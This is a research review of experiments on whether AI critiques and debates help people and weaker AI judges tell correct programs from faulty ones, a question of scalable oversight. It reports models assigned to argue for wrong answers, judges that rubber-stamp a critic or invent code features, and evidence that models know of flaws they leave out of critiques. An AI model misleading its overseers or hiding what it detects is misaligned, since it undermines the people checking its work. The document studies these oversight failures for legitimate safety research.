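CriticGPT's reviewers wrote critiques for an AI company. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied something closer to ordinary code review, in which a developer reads a colleague's code before the team adopts it. The researchers recruited 29 developers with an average of 11.4 years' programming experience and analysed 72 of their reviews. They had planted 48 faults across the programs under review, which were short (75 to 528 lines of Python or Java) and included a maze generator, a stopwatch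 and a to-do list.

The developers reviewed some programs without help, some with a review that GPT-4 had written in response to a simple request, and some with a review that listed every planted fault and nothing else. The researchers wrote this third kind of review themselves, had ChatGPT reword it to sound like an AI system, and told the developers that it came from one.

| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
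|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults already in the review supplied | – | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted faults in the developer's final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Problems of any kind reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines of code commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

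With GPT-4's help, the developers reported more problems but no more of the planted faults. The extra problems were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the planted faults 2.2 out of 3 for severity on average, and the other problems GPT-4 reported 1.6. In one case, GPT-4 missed that a number converter used base 8 for hexadecimal instead of base 16. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant, and there was no sign that the AI review saved time.

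Surprisingly, the developers did no better with GPT-4's review, even though it gave them 42% of the faults. If they had kept those and found half of the rest, as they did when working alone, they would have reached about 71%, but they reached only 50%. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the developers concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had mentioned and barely looked for other faults. The developers' comments also varied less from one person to the next. The researchers suggest that reviewers read the code before seeing the AI review, which would take longer but might catch more faults.

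When given the complete review, the developers kept nearly all the comments and so found nearly all the faults. This shows that people will usually accept a correct report, but not that they can tell one from a false alarm, because that review contained no false alarms. They also kept 89% of GPT-4's comments on average, so they may agree by default.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. GPT-4's review made almost no difference to the estimated odds of finding a planted fault, but the margin of error runs from halving the odds to doubling them. Only about 14 of the 48 planted faults made a program behave wrongly. The rest were problems such as duplicated code, overlong functions and inaccurate documentation, which a reviewer should mention but don't affect whether the program is correct.

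Comparing this study with the CriticGPT study suggests that the quality of the critic matters a great deal. CriticGPT and even plain ChatGPT caught more planted bugs than OpenAI's contractors, so the contractors could benefit from AI reviews, whereas Tufano and colleagues' developers already found about as many faults as GPT-4. In both experiments, though, people who started from an AI review mostly edited it and seldom added to it.

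### Choosing between a working program and a broken one

In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues describe an experiment that directly tested people's verdicts on which program was correct. They took difficult programming-contest problems, similar to those in the CodeContests collection, and sampled solutions to each from ChatGPT until they had one that passed the test suite and one that failed. A critic wrote one critique of each solution. Contractors from the same pool as before saw both programs with their critiques and had 20 minutes to choose the one that worked. They could not run any code.

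The contractors did slightly better with the critiques, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems became harder, with or without a critic.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power compared with the process that produced the programs. To find problems on which people struggled to tell correct programs from incorrect ones, the researchers needed problems that ChatGPT rarely solved, which meant sampling many attempts. If the model solves a problem once in 100 tries, the researchers need about 100 tries on average to get a working program, but the critic gets only one try at explaining what is wrong with a broken one. In the experiment, the critics could not spot the bugs. The researchers did not seriously test whether longer or repeated attempts at critique would have helped.

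The critic was also an early model, about the size of GPT-4, and lacked the search procedure that later allowed CriticGPT to write fuller critiques. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much a current model could help the same contractors. McAleese and colleagues expected the set-up to become more informative as critics improved.

The contractors could not run the programs to test a counterexample, so they had to trace the code by hand or trust the critic. They also had to compare critiques of the incorrect program and the working one, and a critic that looks for faults in correct code is likely to produce false alarms.

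The experiment also couldn't measure false acceptance, because exactly one program in each pair worked. A contractor who saw a serious fault in one program could choose the other without checking it. Someone reviewing a single program can't do this, and has to decide whether the lack of a convincing complaint is enough reason to approve it.

### Showing people inputs and outputs

Two other studies got better verdicts from people, using test cases instead of written critiques. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), 15 programmers each worked on three short Python tasks. Each task had five programs, four faulty ones written by GPT-3.5 and a correct one from the task's benchmark. The programmers had to pick the correct program or say that there was none, and they could run the code. On one task they saw all five programs. On another, they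 first looked at two AI-written tests, each with an input and an expected output, and said whether each test was right. The system then removed the programs that were inconsistent with their answers.

The programmers succeeded 40% of the time when they saw the programs alone and 84% of the time when they judged the tests first. They also reported less mental effort with the tests. When they saw only the input of each test and had to supply the output themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than with no tests.

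One task shows why supplying an output may be harder than checking one. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with 0 as the output agreed with it, but half of the programmers who had to work out the answer themselves said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the AI had proposed it. Another task provides some evidence against this, because both proposed outputs were wrong and every programmer rejected them.

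The comparison favours the tests in two ways. The researchers had used the known solutions to make sure the tests would expose at least one of the faulty programs, and a real critic wouldn't have those solutions. Removing programs also makes guessing easier, since a random choice is right 20% of the time with five programs and 33% with three. That difference is too small to explain the whole rise from 40% to 84%, but with only 15 people, the true benefit could be much smaller or larger than measured.

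*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) used judges who couldn't read code. The programs were SQL database queries written by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. One request was for the first names of students who own both a cat and a dog. A faulty query listed the first names of cat owners and dog owners separately, then returned the names on both lists. The system can expose the mistake with a tiny database in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. Anyone can see that "Alice" shouldn't be in the answer, but the faulty query includes it.

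The system works in four steps:

1. Codex writes many candidate queries, and the system gives each one a probability based on how often Codex produced it or an equivalent.
2. The system searches for a small database, with at most 30 records, on which the likeliest candidates give different answers.
3. A person reads the original request and the database, and picks the right answer from a list.
4. The system raises the probability of the queries that give this answer and lowers the others, then repeats the process with up to two more databases.

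The system doesn't simply discard the queries that disagree, because the person may be wrong. Suppose there are two candidates with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and people pick the right answer 90% of the time. If someone picks the second query's answer, its new probability is

(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 86%.

Eleven people with no programming background labelled 240 requests this way. The resulting top-ranked query was correct for 75% of the requests, compared with 59% for Codex's first choice. The database experts who labelled the same requests for the original data set were also right 75% of the time.

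The method works by giving the judge a case small enough to work out, such as N = 10 for a program that counts primes. But it needs a correct query among the candidates. If all of them make the same mistake, no database will distinguish them, and the person will never see a question that exposes it. Zhong and colleagues' method also requires the person to know what the request means, so the machine does the programming while the human still makes the judgements about the specification.

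These tasks were far easier than the contest problems that CriticGPT's predecessor failed on, and on those problems the critic had only one attempt to find the bug. So the studies don't prove that a test case works better than a written critique of the same bug. But they show that people can judge code more accurately when a machine finds the right example for them.

### Debates before people who cannot program

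A group at New York University tested whether non-programmers could judge code with help from a debate. Each question showed a function, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to say which output the function would produce. In the debates, two language models argued, one for each output. In the consultancies, a single model argued for an output the researchers picked at random, so it defended the wrong one about half the time. Judges could question the models and search the web.

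The group ran two pilots with five judges each. In each pilot, every judge saw two debates and two consultancies, covering the same four questions. The first pilot used easy functions from HumanEval, a set of basic Python exercises, with GPT-4 Turbo as the debater. In the second, the group used harder functions from APPS, switched to Claude 3 Opus, and gave the models a step-by-step record of the function's run. The side defending the wrong answer received a version that another copy of Claude had altered to support it.

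The models were bad at arguing for wrong answers. One function counted the sentences in a text that begin with "I", and its input was "Hello world". The right answer is 0, but a consultant assigned to argue for 1 claimed that the text met the condition through a "unique, conceptual logic". The judge did not believe it. In the second pilot, a consultant said that 14 was less than 5. Claude refused to help when its instructions mentioned lying or misleading the judge, so the researchers had to remove those instructions. On the harder questions, the models defending the right answer also made many mistakes.

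Judges did well even in the consultancies, where nobody contradicted the model, so the researcher who described the pilots does not count them against debate. Debate is supposed to help when a model knows enough to fool the judge. If judges can already see through a lone dishonest model, debate has little left to improve, and similar scores in the two conditions would not show whether it works. Some judges didn't need the models at all. One found the answer by working through the function by hand.

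The group abandoned the project in that form. Ten debates per pilot were too few to detect anything but an enormous effect. The task was also narrower than judging a whole program, since each question concerned a single input.

### People's tendency to agree

A critic can help only if people are willing to disagree with the proposer and able to disagree with the critic when it is wrong. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are short statements in code about what a function's output must satisfy. A critic that says an output is wrong relies on a statement of this kind, so the experiment bears on whether people would notice if the critic had the specification wrong.

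One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. A faulty assertion for it looked reasonable but kept the duplicates from the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the assertion would have required [1, 1] and rejected the correct output, [1].

The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were equally confident in both cases, about 4 out of 5. When ten other programmers thought aloud while doing the task, they often compared each part of the assertion with the function's description. Programmers can notice a missing requirement this way, but they can miss an error in how the parts fit together.

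Plain English explanations didn't help people overall. People gave worse verdicts with inaccurate explanations than with accurate ones, a difference about equivalent to a fall from 65% to 52% correct. Inaccurate explanations also made people more confident than no explanation did. Older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote the assertions and most of the explanations. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but an occasional mistake from a usually reliable model might be even harder to notice.

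Evidence from question answering, not code, suggests that an opposing argument may help people when the model is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers. They could talk to a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

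Fewer false acceptances could be useful for training a model even if overall accuracy stayed the same. But in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, people who checked the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model had beaten both the model and people working alone. They found that the participants had probably succeeded partly by using facts that the model lacked, and there will be fewer such facts as models improve.

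Experiments on repairing code give mixed results. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, had an AI system split faulty solutions into simpler pieces, which helped non-experts solve 33.3% more problems and work 3.3 times as fast. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers with AI help fixed fewer programs correctly than those without it. Novices benefited from the AI, but experienced programmers did slightly better without it. People repairing a program already know it is faulty, so neither study shows whether AI help would improve their decisions to accept or reject programs.

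### The missing experiment with stronger critics

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 has tested how accurately people judge whole programs with help from a critic much stronger than CriticGPT. Research on workplace tools has mostly addressed other questions. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), for example, developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried two AI review tools. They generally preferred the tool that gave its review at the start to the one that waited for questions, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show which tool would have led to fewer bad approvals.

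In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of AI-written changes to shared code, still called for controlled experiments on how such changes affect reviewers' judgement. It also called for research into which kinds of evidence, including review by another AI, improve a review. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported verdicts on code made with and without a critic and scored against test suites, but their judges were language models rather than people.

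## Does debate help a weaker AI judge code?

An AI judge can read a thousand debates for less than $100, so most experiments on debates about code have used AI judges instead of people. In the most detailed experiment, from May 2026, a critique from a stronger model roughly halved the number of faulty programs that one judge accepted, but made almost no difference for two others.

### Earlier experiments

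*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine kinds of question, one of which involved code. For the code question, the judge read a grade-school arithmetic problem and two short Python programs, and had to pick the program that computed the right answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

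Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on the coding task, as it did on the other tasks. But consultancy is a weak baseline, because the consultant had to defend the wrong program half the time. For the stronger baseline of a judge working alone, Kenton and colleagues group coding with four other tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Across these tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B did worse with debate than alone, probably because it was too weak to make much use of the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse, but it was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no stronger than the judge.

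In cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen anyway, judges believed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, judges noticed wrong answers much more often but trusted right answers somewhat less.

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results with newer models. They used Python tasks and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids. Verdicts were less accurate after debate than after consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and more accurate in one. In one version, two proposers each wrote a program and then debated. When both programs were wrong, the judge, GPT-5-nano, gave the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suspected that the judge saw two confident debaters and assumed one had to be right.

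They later blamed the Python results on faulty tests and specifications, but this can't explain all the losses. Half of the 16 comparisons used the puzzles, which have a single exact answer and no test suite, so at least three of the 11 losses must have come from puzzles. The Python tasks had also been through a first round of repairs. Weak judges and the two-proposer format may well have contributed.

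### The contest problems

For the May experiment, Elasky and colleagues used a single proposer and harder problems. They took 1,000 problems from CodeContests+ and kept 976 after removing those that timed out. In each of three pairings, the same model played proposer and critic, and a smaller model from the same developer was the judge. The proposer always solved more of the problems than the judge, though not by a huge margin. For example, Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7%, and its judge, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 65.2%.

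Each judge assessed the same programs alone, in consultancy, with a single critique, and in a debate with rebuttals. The judges did not run the programs, so they could check a counterexample only by tracing the code line by line. The critic could agree with the proposer, and was told that it would lose if it objected to a program that the judge then found correct.

The table shows the results for the two Qwen3.5 models, converted from the reported percentages to 1,000 programs.

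| | Judge alone | Consultancy | Single critique | Debate with rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted, of 737 | 690 | 702 | 703 | 703 |
| Incorrect programs accepted, of 263 | 170 | 160 | 79 | 87 |
| False acceptance rate | 65% | 61% | 30% | 33% |
| Incorrect share of all accepted programs | 20% | 19% | 10% | 11% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

With a critic, the judge rejected many more faulty programs and accepted about as many correct ones. Elasky and colleagues report that false acceptances fell from 16.0% of all verdicts in consultancy to 8.7% in debate. Counting only the faulty programs, the judge accepted about 61% after consultancy and still accepted about 33% after debate.

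Macro-F1, their main measure, combines two scores, one for the correct programs and one for the incorrect ones. For either class,

F1 = 2 × R ÷ (2 × R + M),

where R is the number of programs in that class that the judge labels correctly, and M is the total number of mistakes the judge makes in both classes. After a debate, the judge wrongly rejected 34 programs and wrongly accepted 87, so M is 121:

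- correct programs: 2 × 703 ÷ (2 × 703 + 121) = 0.92
- incorrect programs: 2 × 176 ÷ (2 × 176 + 121) = 0.74

Macro-F1, the average of the two, was 0.83. In consultancy, the score for incorrect programs was 0.51 because the judge caught only 103 of them.

An update in June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, gives the macro-F1 for all three pairings.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | Single critique | Debate with rebuttals |
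|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points for the first pairing (a point is 0.01). The differences for the other two pairings were not significant (+1.4 and −0.2 points). The experiment could reliably detect only gains of at least 3 to 5 points or so, so debate may have helped those judges a little. On ARC-AGI-2, a newer set of grid puzzles, two pairings of Google and Anthropic models gained 14.0 and 15.7 points.

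### How much depends on the judge's instructions

Qwen3.5-35B scored lower on its own than the much smaller Qwen3-4B, though the two were judging different programs. The low score was partly due to the judge's instructions, which were to trace an example, distrust the proposer's defence, find a concrete failing input before rejecting a program, and lean towards acceptance when in doubt.

Under these instructions, the judge sometimes invented bugs. One program updated a list only if a variable was not −1. The judge claimed that the update would corrupt the list when the variable was −1, overlooking the condition on the line above. The proposer and the critic had both said the program was correct, and it passed all ten tests.

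Elasky and colleagues removed the four instructions and ran the judge again. Its score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy but only from 0.83 to 0.85 in debate. That cut debate's lead to 7.3 points, which they consider the more reliable estimate. When they used Qwen3.5-122B, the critic's own model, as the judge, debate led by 3.3 points with the original instructions and by 1.9 with the simpler ones. The smaller lead was not statistically significant.

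In all these reruns, the scores with a critic stayed between 0.83 and 0.85, while the scores without one went up. A critic seems to bring the judge up to a certain level, so it adds less when a better model or prompt has already brought the judge close to it. However, the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in all four arrangements, perhaps partly because more of its verdicts came back in a format the software could not read.

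### More text and more turns

A debate also gives the judge more to read than consultancy does, and takes more computing power. To test whether this explained the gain, Elasky and colleagues used two consultants, who each wrote and defended a program without seeing the other's work. Macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points for the two Qwen3.5 models, which was not significant, and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller Qwen pairing. The test did not include gpt-oss. The control is imperfect because the second consultant defended its own program and added nothing to the discussion of the first program.

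Rebuttals made almost no difference. A rebuttal here is anything the two sides say after the proposer writes its program and the critic gives its initial view with reasons. For the pairing that benefited from a critic, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 96.3% of programs. Of the 36 verdicts that changed, 22 went from rejection to acceptance and 14 went the other way. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one turn and three.

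A correct rebuttal can fail to settle a debate. In one exchange, a critic traced a correct program but missed a line that reduced a counter, so it predicted the wrong output. The proposer pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated its faulty trace. The judge still had to work through the code to see who was right.

The single critique was also cheaper, at about 2.1 cents per problem, compared with 3.5 cents for consultancy and 5.9 cents for a debate with rebuttals, not counting the cost of writing the program. Anyone who only wants a verdict could therefore skip the rebuttals. They might still be useful in training, which the experiment did not test.

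### Why one judge benefited and two did not

Models are often better at checking a program than at writing one, but this doesn't guarantee that a critic will help the judge. In the May experiment, every model that wrote solutions was better at judging them than at solving the problems. This was just as true of the gpt-oss and small Qwen pairings, where the critic did not help. The judge may also be better at checking programs than at writing them, in which case the critic can add little.

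Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps under two conditions. It must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, and the judge must treat the critic's objections as claims to check. The critic–judge gap measures how far the critic is ahead:

critic–judge gap = critic's macro-F1 − macro-F1 of the judge alone

The verification rate measures how often the judge did its own checking, for example by tracing the program or constructing a counterexample. The critics' scores in the table are calculated from their reported error counts.

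| | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's macro-F1 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Judge's macro-F1 alone | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Critic–judge gap, in points | about +20 | about −6 | about +1 |
| Faulty programs the critic endorsed | 27% | 53% | 37% |
| Verification rate, judge alone | 94% | 67% | 61% |
| Verification rate, consultancy | 99% | 82% | 67% |
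| Verification rate, single critique | 97% | 16% | 25% |
| Verification rate, debate with rebuttals | 98% | 31% | 53% |

The gpt-oss critic endorsed 53% of the faulty programs, while its judge accepted only about 40% of them when working alone, so the critic could offer the judge little help. The small Qwen critic was about as accurate as its judge.

Judges also behaved differently when they saw a debate. One problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, where a node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it. The proposer's program ruled out only values of s below n, but the true minimum is 2n − 1. Without the debate, Qwen3.5-35B traced the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, then accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge worked out the minimum itself, then made up its own test with n =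 3 and s = 3. The program treats this case as possible, but the subtree sizes of a three-node tree add up to at least 5, so the judge correctly rejected the program.

The gpt-oss judge failed to do this on a problem where the right answer for n = 0 is 1. The program prints 4. The critic said that the program failed on this input, but wrongly claimed it would print 0. The judge replied with a table in which it claimed that the code had a special case printing 1 for n = 0. The code has no such case, and the judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

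The verification rates are rough estimates. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, rated 51 to 89 transcripts for each figure, and nobody checked its ratings by hand. Sampling error alone is about 10 to 13 points either way. The fall from 82% to 16% for gpt-oss is much larger than that, but smaller differences may be due to chance.

It is also impossible to tell which condition matters more, because both held for the three pairings that gained (the two on grid puzzles and one on code) and neither held for the other two. The pairings that gained also used the most capable models, so some other ability could explain the gains. Elasky and colleagues accept that five pairings can support only a hypothesis. They recommend measuring the gap on a small set of labelled programs before relying on a critic.

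### Does the judge check the critic or just agree with it?

The June update compares the judges' recall, a measure of how many cases they label correctly, when the critic was right and when it was wrong. Recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong for Qwen3.5-35B, from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss-20B, and from 0.775 to 0.522 for Qwen3-4B. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping", even though their instructions were to check everything for themselves.

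The figures don't prove this, because critics tend to be wrong about difficult programs, which the judge might also have got wrong without help. The judge and critic in each pairing also come from the same developer and may share blind spots. A better test would compare the judge's verdicts on those programs with and without the critic.

The error rates suggest that the judge added little. The Qwen3.5-122B critic was wrong about 10.7% of the programs, while the judge was wrong about 11.3% after reading its critique and 12.1% after a full debate. Always accepting the critic's verdict would have been slightly more accurate. This judge's verification rate of 97% or 98% doesn't contradict that, because it covers only correct verdicts. The judge may have checked the critic's claims carefully when they were true and still failed to notice when they were false.

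This matters a lot for scalable oversight, which needs a judge because nobody can simply trust the stronger model. It may not matter much for ordinary code review, since a team could use the critic's verdict directly.

### Is macro-F1 a fair measure?

Julian Michael, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, questioned the choice of macro-F1. Consultancy makes judges more likely to answer "correct", and macro-F1 can score a judge lower for favouring one answer, even if its verdicts are no less informative than a balanced judge's.

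Suppose that 50 of 100 programs are correct and a judge guesses without reading them. If it says "correct" half the time, it labels 25 programs in each class correctly and makes 50 mistakes. Both F1 scores are 50 ÷ (50 + 50), so macro-F1 is 0.50. If it says "correct" 90% of the time, it gets 45 of the correct programs right, but only 5 of the incorrect ones. It still makes 50 mistakes:

- correct programs: 90 ÷ (90 + 50) = 0.64
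- incorrect programs: 10 ÷ (10 + 50) = 0.17

Macro-F1 is now only about 0.41, so one judge appears to be 9 points better than the other, even though both are guessing and are right half the time.

In their reply, Elasky and colleagues agreed with the point and calculated how much difference it made. Qwen3.5-35B accepted 86.4% of programs in consultancy and 79.0% in debate. With 73.7% of the programs correct, random guessing at those rates would score 0.487 in consultancy and 0.498 in debate. The difference of 0.011 accounts for about 1 of the 14 points.

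They also used balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of correct programs that the judge accepts and the percentage of incorrect programs that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50% however often the judge says "correct". Debate raised balanced accuracy by 14.3 points over consultancy for the two Qwen3.5 models (95% confidence interval 10.8 to 17.5). For the gpt-oss and small Qwen pairings, the changes were +1.1 and −0.7 points, neither significant.

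The reply also cites Youden's J, a measure from diagnostic testing:

J = share of correct programs accepted + share of incorrect programs rejected − 1

This measure is zero for random guessing and equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it can't provide independent confirmation. Ordinary accuracy rose by 7.6 points for the Qwen3.5 models, a smaller rise because nearly three-quarters of the programs were correct and the judge already accepted almost all of those. Michael's criticism of macro-F1 is valid, but the improvement appears on every measure.

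### Is it still a debate if the critic can agree?

Michael also objected that the format was not really adversarial. The critic reasons about the program, decides whether it agrees, and shares its reasoning. To him this sounded like "a scaffolded grader", a model that grades programs with some extra steps added. He thought oversight research should test debaters who are trying to beat each other.

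Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format was not adversarial. They let the critic choose its side so that the comparison with open consultancy would be fair. For future training, they propose a game in which the two sides compete for reward when they disagree. When they agree, neither side gains reward, and both lose if their shared answer is wrong.

The seriousness of the objection depends on the experiment's purpose. A team that wants fewer faulty programs has no reason to make its critic argue against correct ones. But according to the theory of debate, a judge can find the truth even when a capable debater tries to hide it, and no model in this experiment had been trained to deceive the judge. A judge that mostly deferred to the critic did well because the critic was usually right. The same habit would be dangerous with a critic that argued for accepting a faulty program.

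### Can AI judges stand in for people?

These findings apply to human reviewers only if people respond to critics the way AI judges do. No known experiment has given both the same critiques of whole programs. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes New York University pilots with non-programmers, but they ended too early to provide a comparison. The available evidence comes from other subjects.

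*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested people and AI judges on reading comprehension, using a text that the debaters had read but the judges could not see. People were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with consultancy, where the adviser has no opponent, and 88% with debate. AI judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time. Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both, but its lead over consultancy was 22 points for AI judges and only 10 for people. An experiment with AI judges alone would therefore have exaggerated the benefit of having an opponent.

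Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) reported a sharper contrast in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for a set of experiments on little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one. In the basic debate condition, participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

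The human result is encouraging but uncertain. The debate group happened to start 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. It finished 9 points ahead of the consultancy group, but the percentages imply groups of only 92 and 80 people, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

The effect of debate on AI judges varied widely. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant, and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models started far ahead of the people, so debate had less to add. They had probably learned many of the facts in training.

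Carro and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by instructing the models to hold either a true or a false belief about each general topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then fell from 52.3% to 50.8%, but GPT-4o improved by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10, both significantly, so the paper's title overstates the results. The instructions also asked the models to stay in character and to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason. A model that kept its false belief might have been following the instruction to stay in character.

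Judging code differs from judging facts like these because a reader can trace a program on the input that a critic names, but can't work out by reasoning alone whether a government banned a type of aircraft. People may trace programs better or worse than an AI judge does, and in practice they can run them. The code results also vary too much between models for any one model to represent people. A critic made a large difference to Qwen3.5-35B's judgments and almost none to gpt-oss-20B's, so a developer's prediction for human reviewers would depend on which model they tested.

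## Which abilities make a code critic useful?

The critic–judge gap rates a critic on one skill, giving the right verdict on a program. A judge may need more than a verdict. Faced with the /safedir function, a useful critic might:

- tell that the function is wrong
- locate the fault, which is in the line that checks how the path begins
- produce an input that exposes the fault, such as /safedir-private/salaries.txt
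- stay silent about a repaired version that has no fault.

A model can be good at one of these abilities and poor at another. Researchers have also measured most of them in isolation, with no judge reading the critic's report.

### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked whether a model that can tell an answer is poor can also point out the flaw to a person. They compared generation (G), discrimination (D) and critique (C). To put all three on one scale, they had a model write two answers and keep one, which is best-of-N with N = 2:

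- G is the average quality of a single answer.
- D is the average quality when the model keeps the answer it rates as less likely to be flawed.
- C is the average quality when the model critiques both answers, a person rates how valid and serious each critique is, and the researchers keep the answer with the milder critique.

Suppose a model's programs are right half the time. At least one of two attempts will be right 75% of the time, so no method of choosing between them can pick a correct program more often than that. If choosing by the model's own ratings picks a correct program 65% of the time, and choosing by its critiques does so 60% of the time, the gaps are as follows.

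| Gap | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GD | D − G = 15 points | How well the model can tell that its own answers are poor |
| GC | C − G = 10 points | How much its critiques help a person choose |
| CD | D − C = 5 points | How much it can detect but not explain |

None of the tasks in the 2022 experiments involved code. The GD and GC gaps were positive wherever the models could do the task at all. The CD gap was positive for summaries of passages and for a logic puzzle, but negative for addition and reading comprehension. As models got larger, the CD gap on summaries stayed about the same. Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that even large models had relevant knowledge that did not appear in their critiques.

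A positive CD gap doesn't prove that the model is withholding a flaw it has detected. The discriminator might rate a summary poorly because it recognises the style of a writer whose summaries are usually poor, without detecting any flaw in that summary. The measure also favours critique somewhat, since a person discards invalid critiques but nobody corrects the discriminator's ratings.

For code, McAleese and colleagues found many cases of the opposite, in which critics caught bugs that a discriminator missed. They trained discriminators on pairs of good and bad programs to estimate the probability that a program was good. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to extract a model's knowledge, and left measuring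 the gap to later work.

The discriminator had the more demanding task because it had to give a single verdict on code that might have been correct, whereas a critic got credit for mentioning the planted bug even if its other comments were wrong. Still, a developer who chose critics only by the accuracy of their verdicts could reject one that writes useful reports.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

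A critic can also be right that a program is faulty but wrong about why. Recchia and colleagues found evidence of this in Python650, a set of 648 Python programs in *FindTheFlaws*. About half were correct. The rest contained a subtle bug that GPT-4 had inserted, and the researchers kept only bugs that GPT-4 then missed when it reviewed the code. GPT-4 wrote one argument that each program was correct and another that it was faulty, and programmers checked both. Of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict, 323 contained a mistake. For the faulty programs, the instructions had told GPT-4 that there was a bug, so its mistakes in those arguments were failures to explain the bug, not to detect it.

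Other models then had to say what was wrong with GPT-4's arguments. OpenAI's o3-mini identified the problem 60% of the time when an argument reached the wrong verdict, but only 24% of the time when the verdict was right and the reasoning was flawed. Human experts did about as well, at 60% and 26%. Some of the answers marked wrong probably reflect disagreement about which mistake matters, because an AI grader compared each answer with a single expert's explanation. But the drop suggests that a judge who agrees with a critic's conclusion will seldom notice that its explanation is wrong, and a developer who uses that explanation to repair the program will look in the wrong place.

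Python650 has no expert descriptions of the bugs, so it can't be used to measure how often a critic locates one. On graduate-level science questions, where such descriptions exist, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar accuracy in telling correct solutions from flawed ones (70% and 75%), but GPT-4o named the first error in 41% of the flawed solutions, compared with 65% for Claude. If the same is true of code, two critics with similar accuracy could differ a great deal in how useful their reports are.

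### How a proposed counterexample is checked

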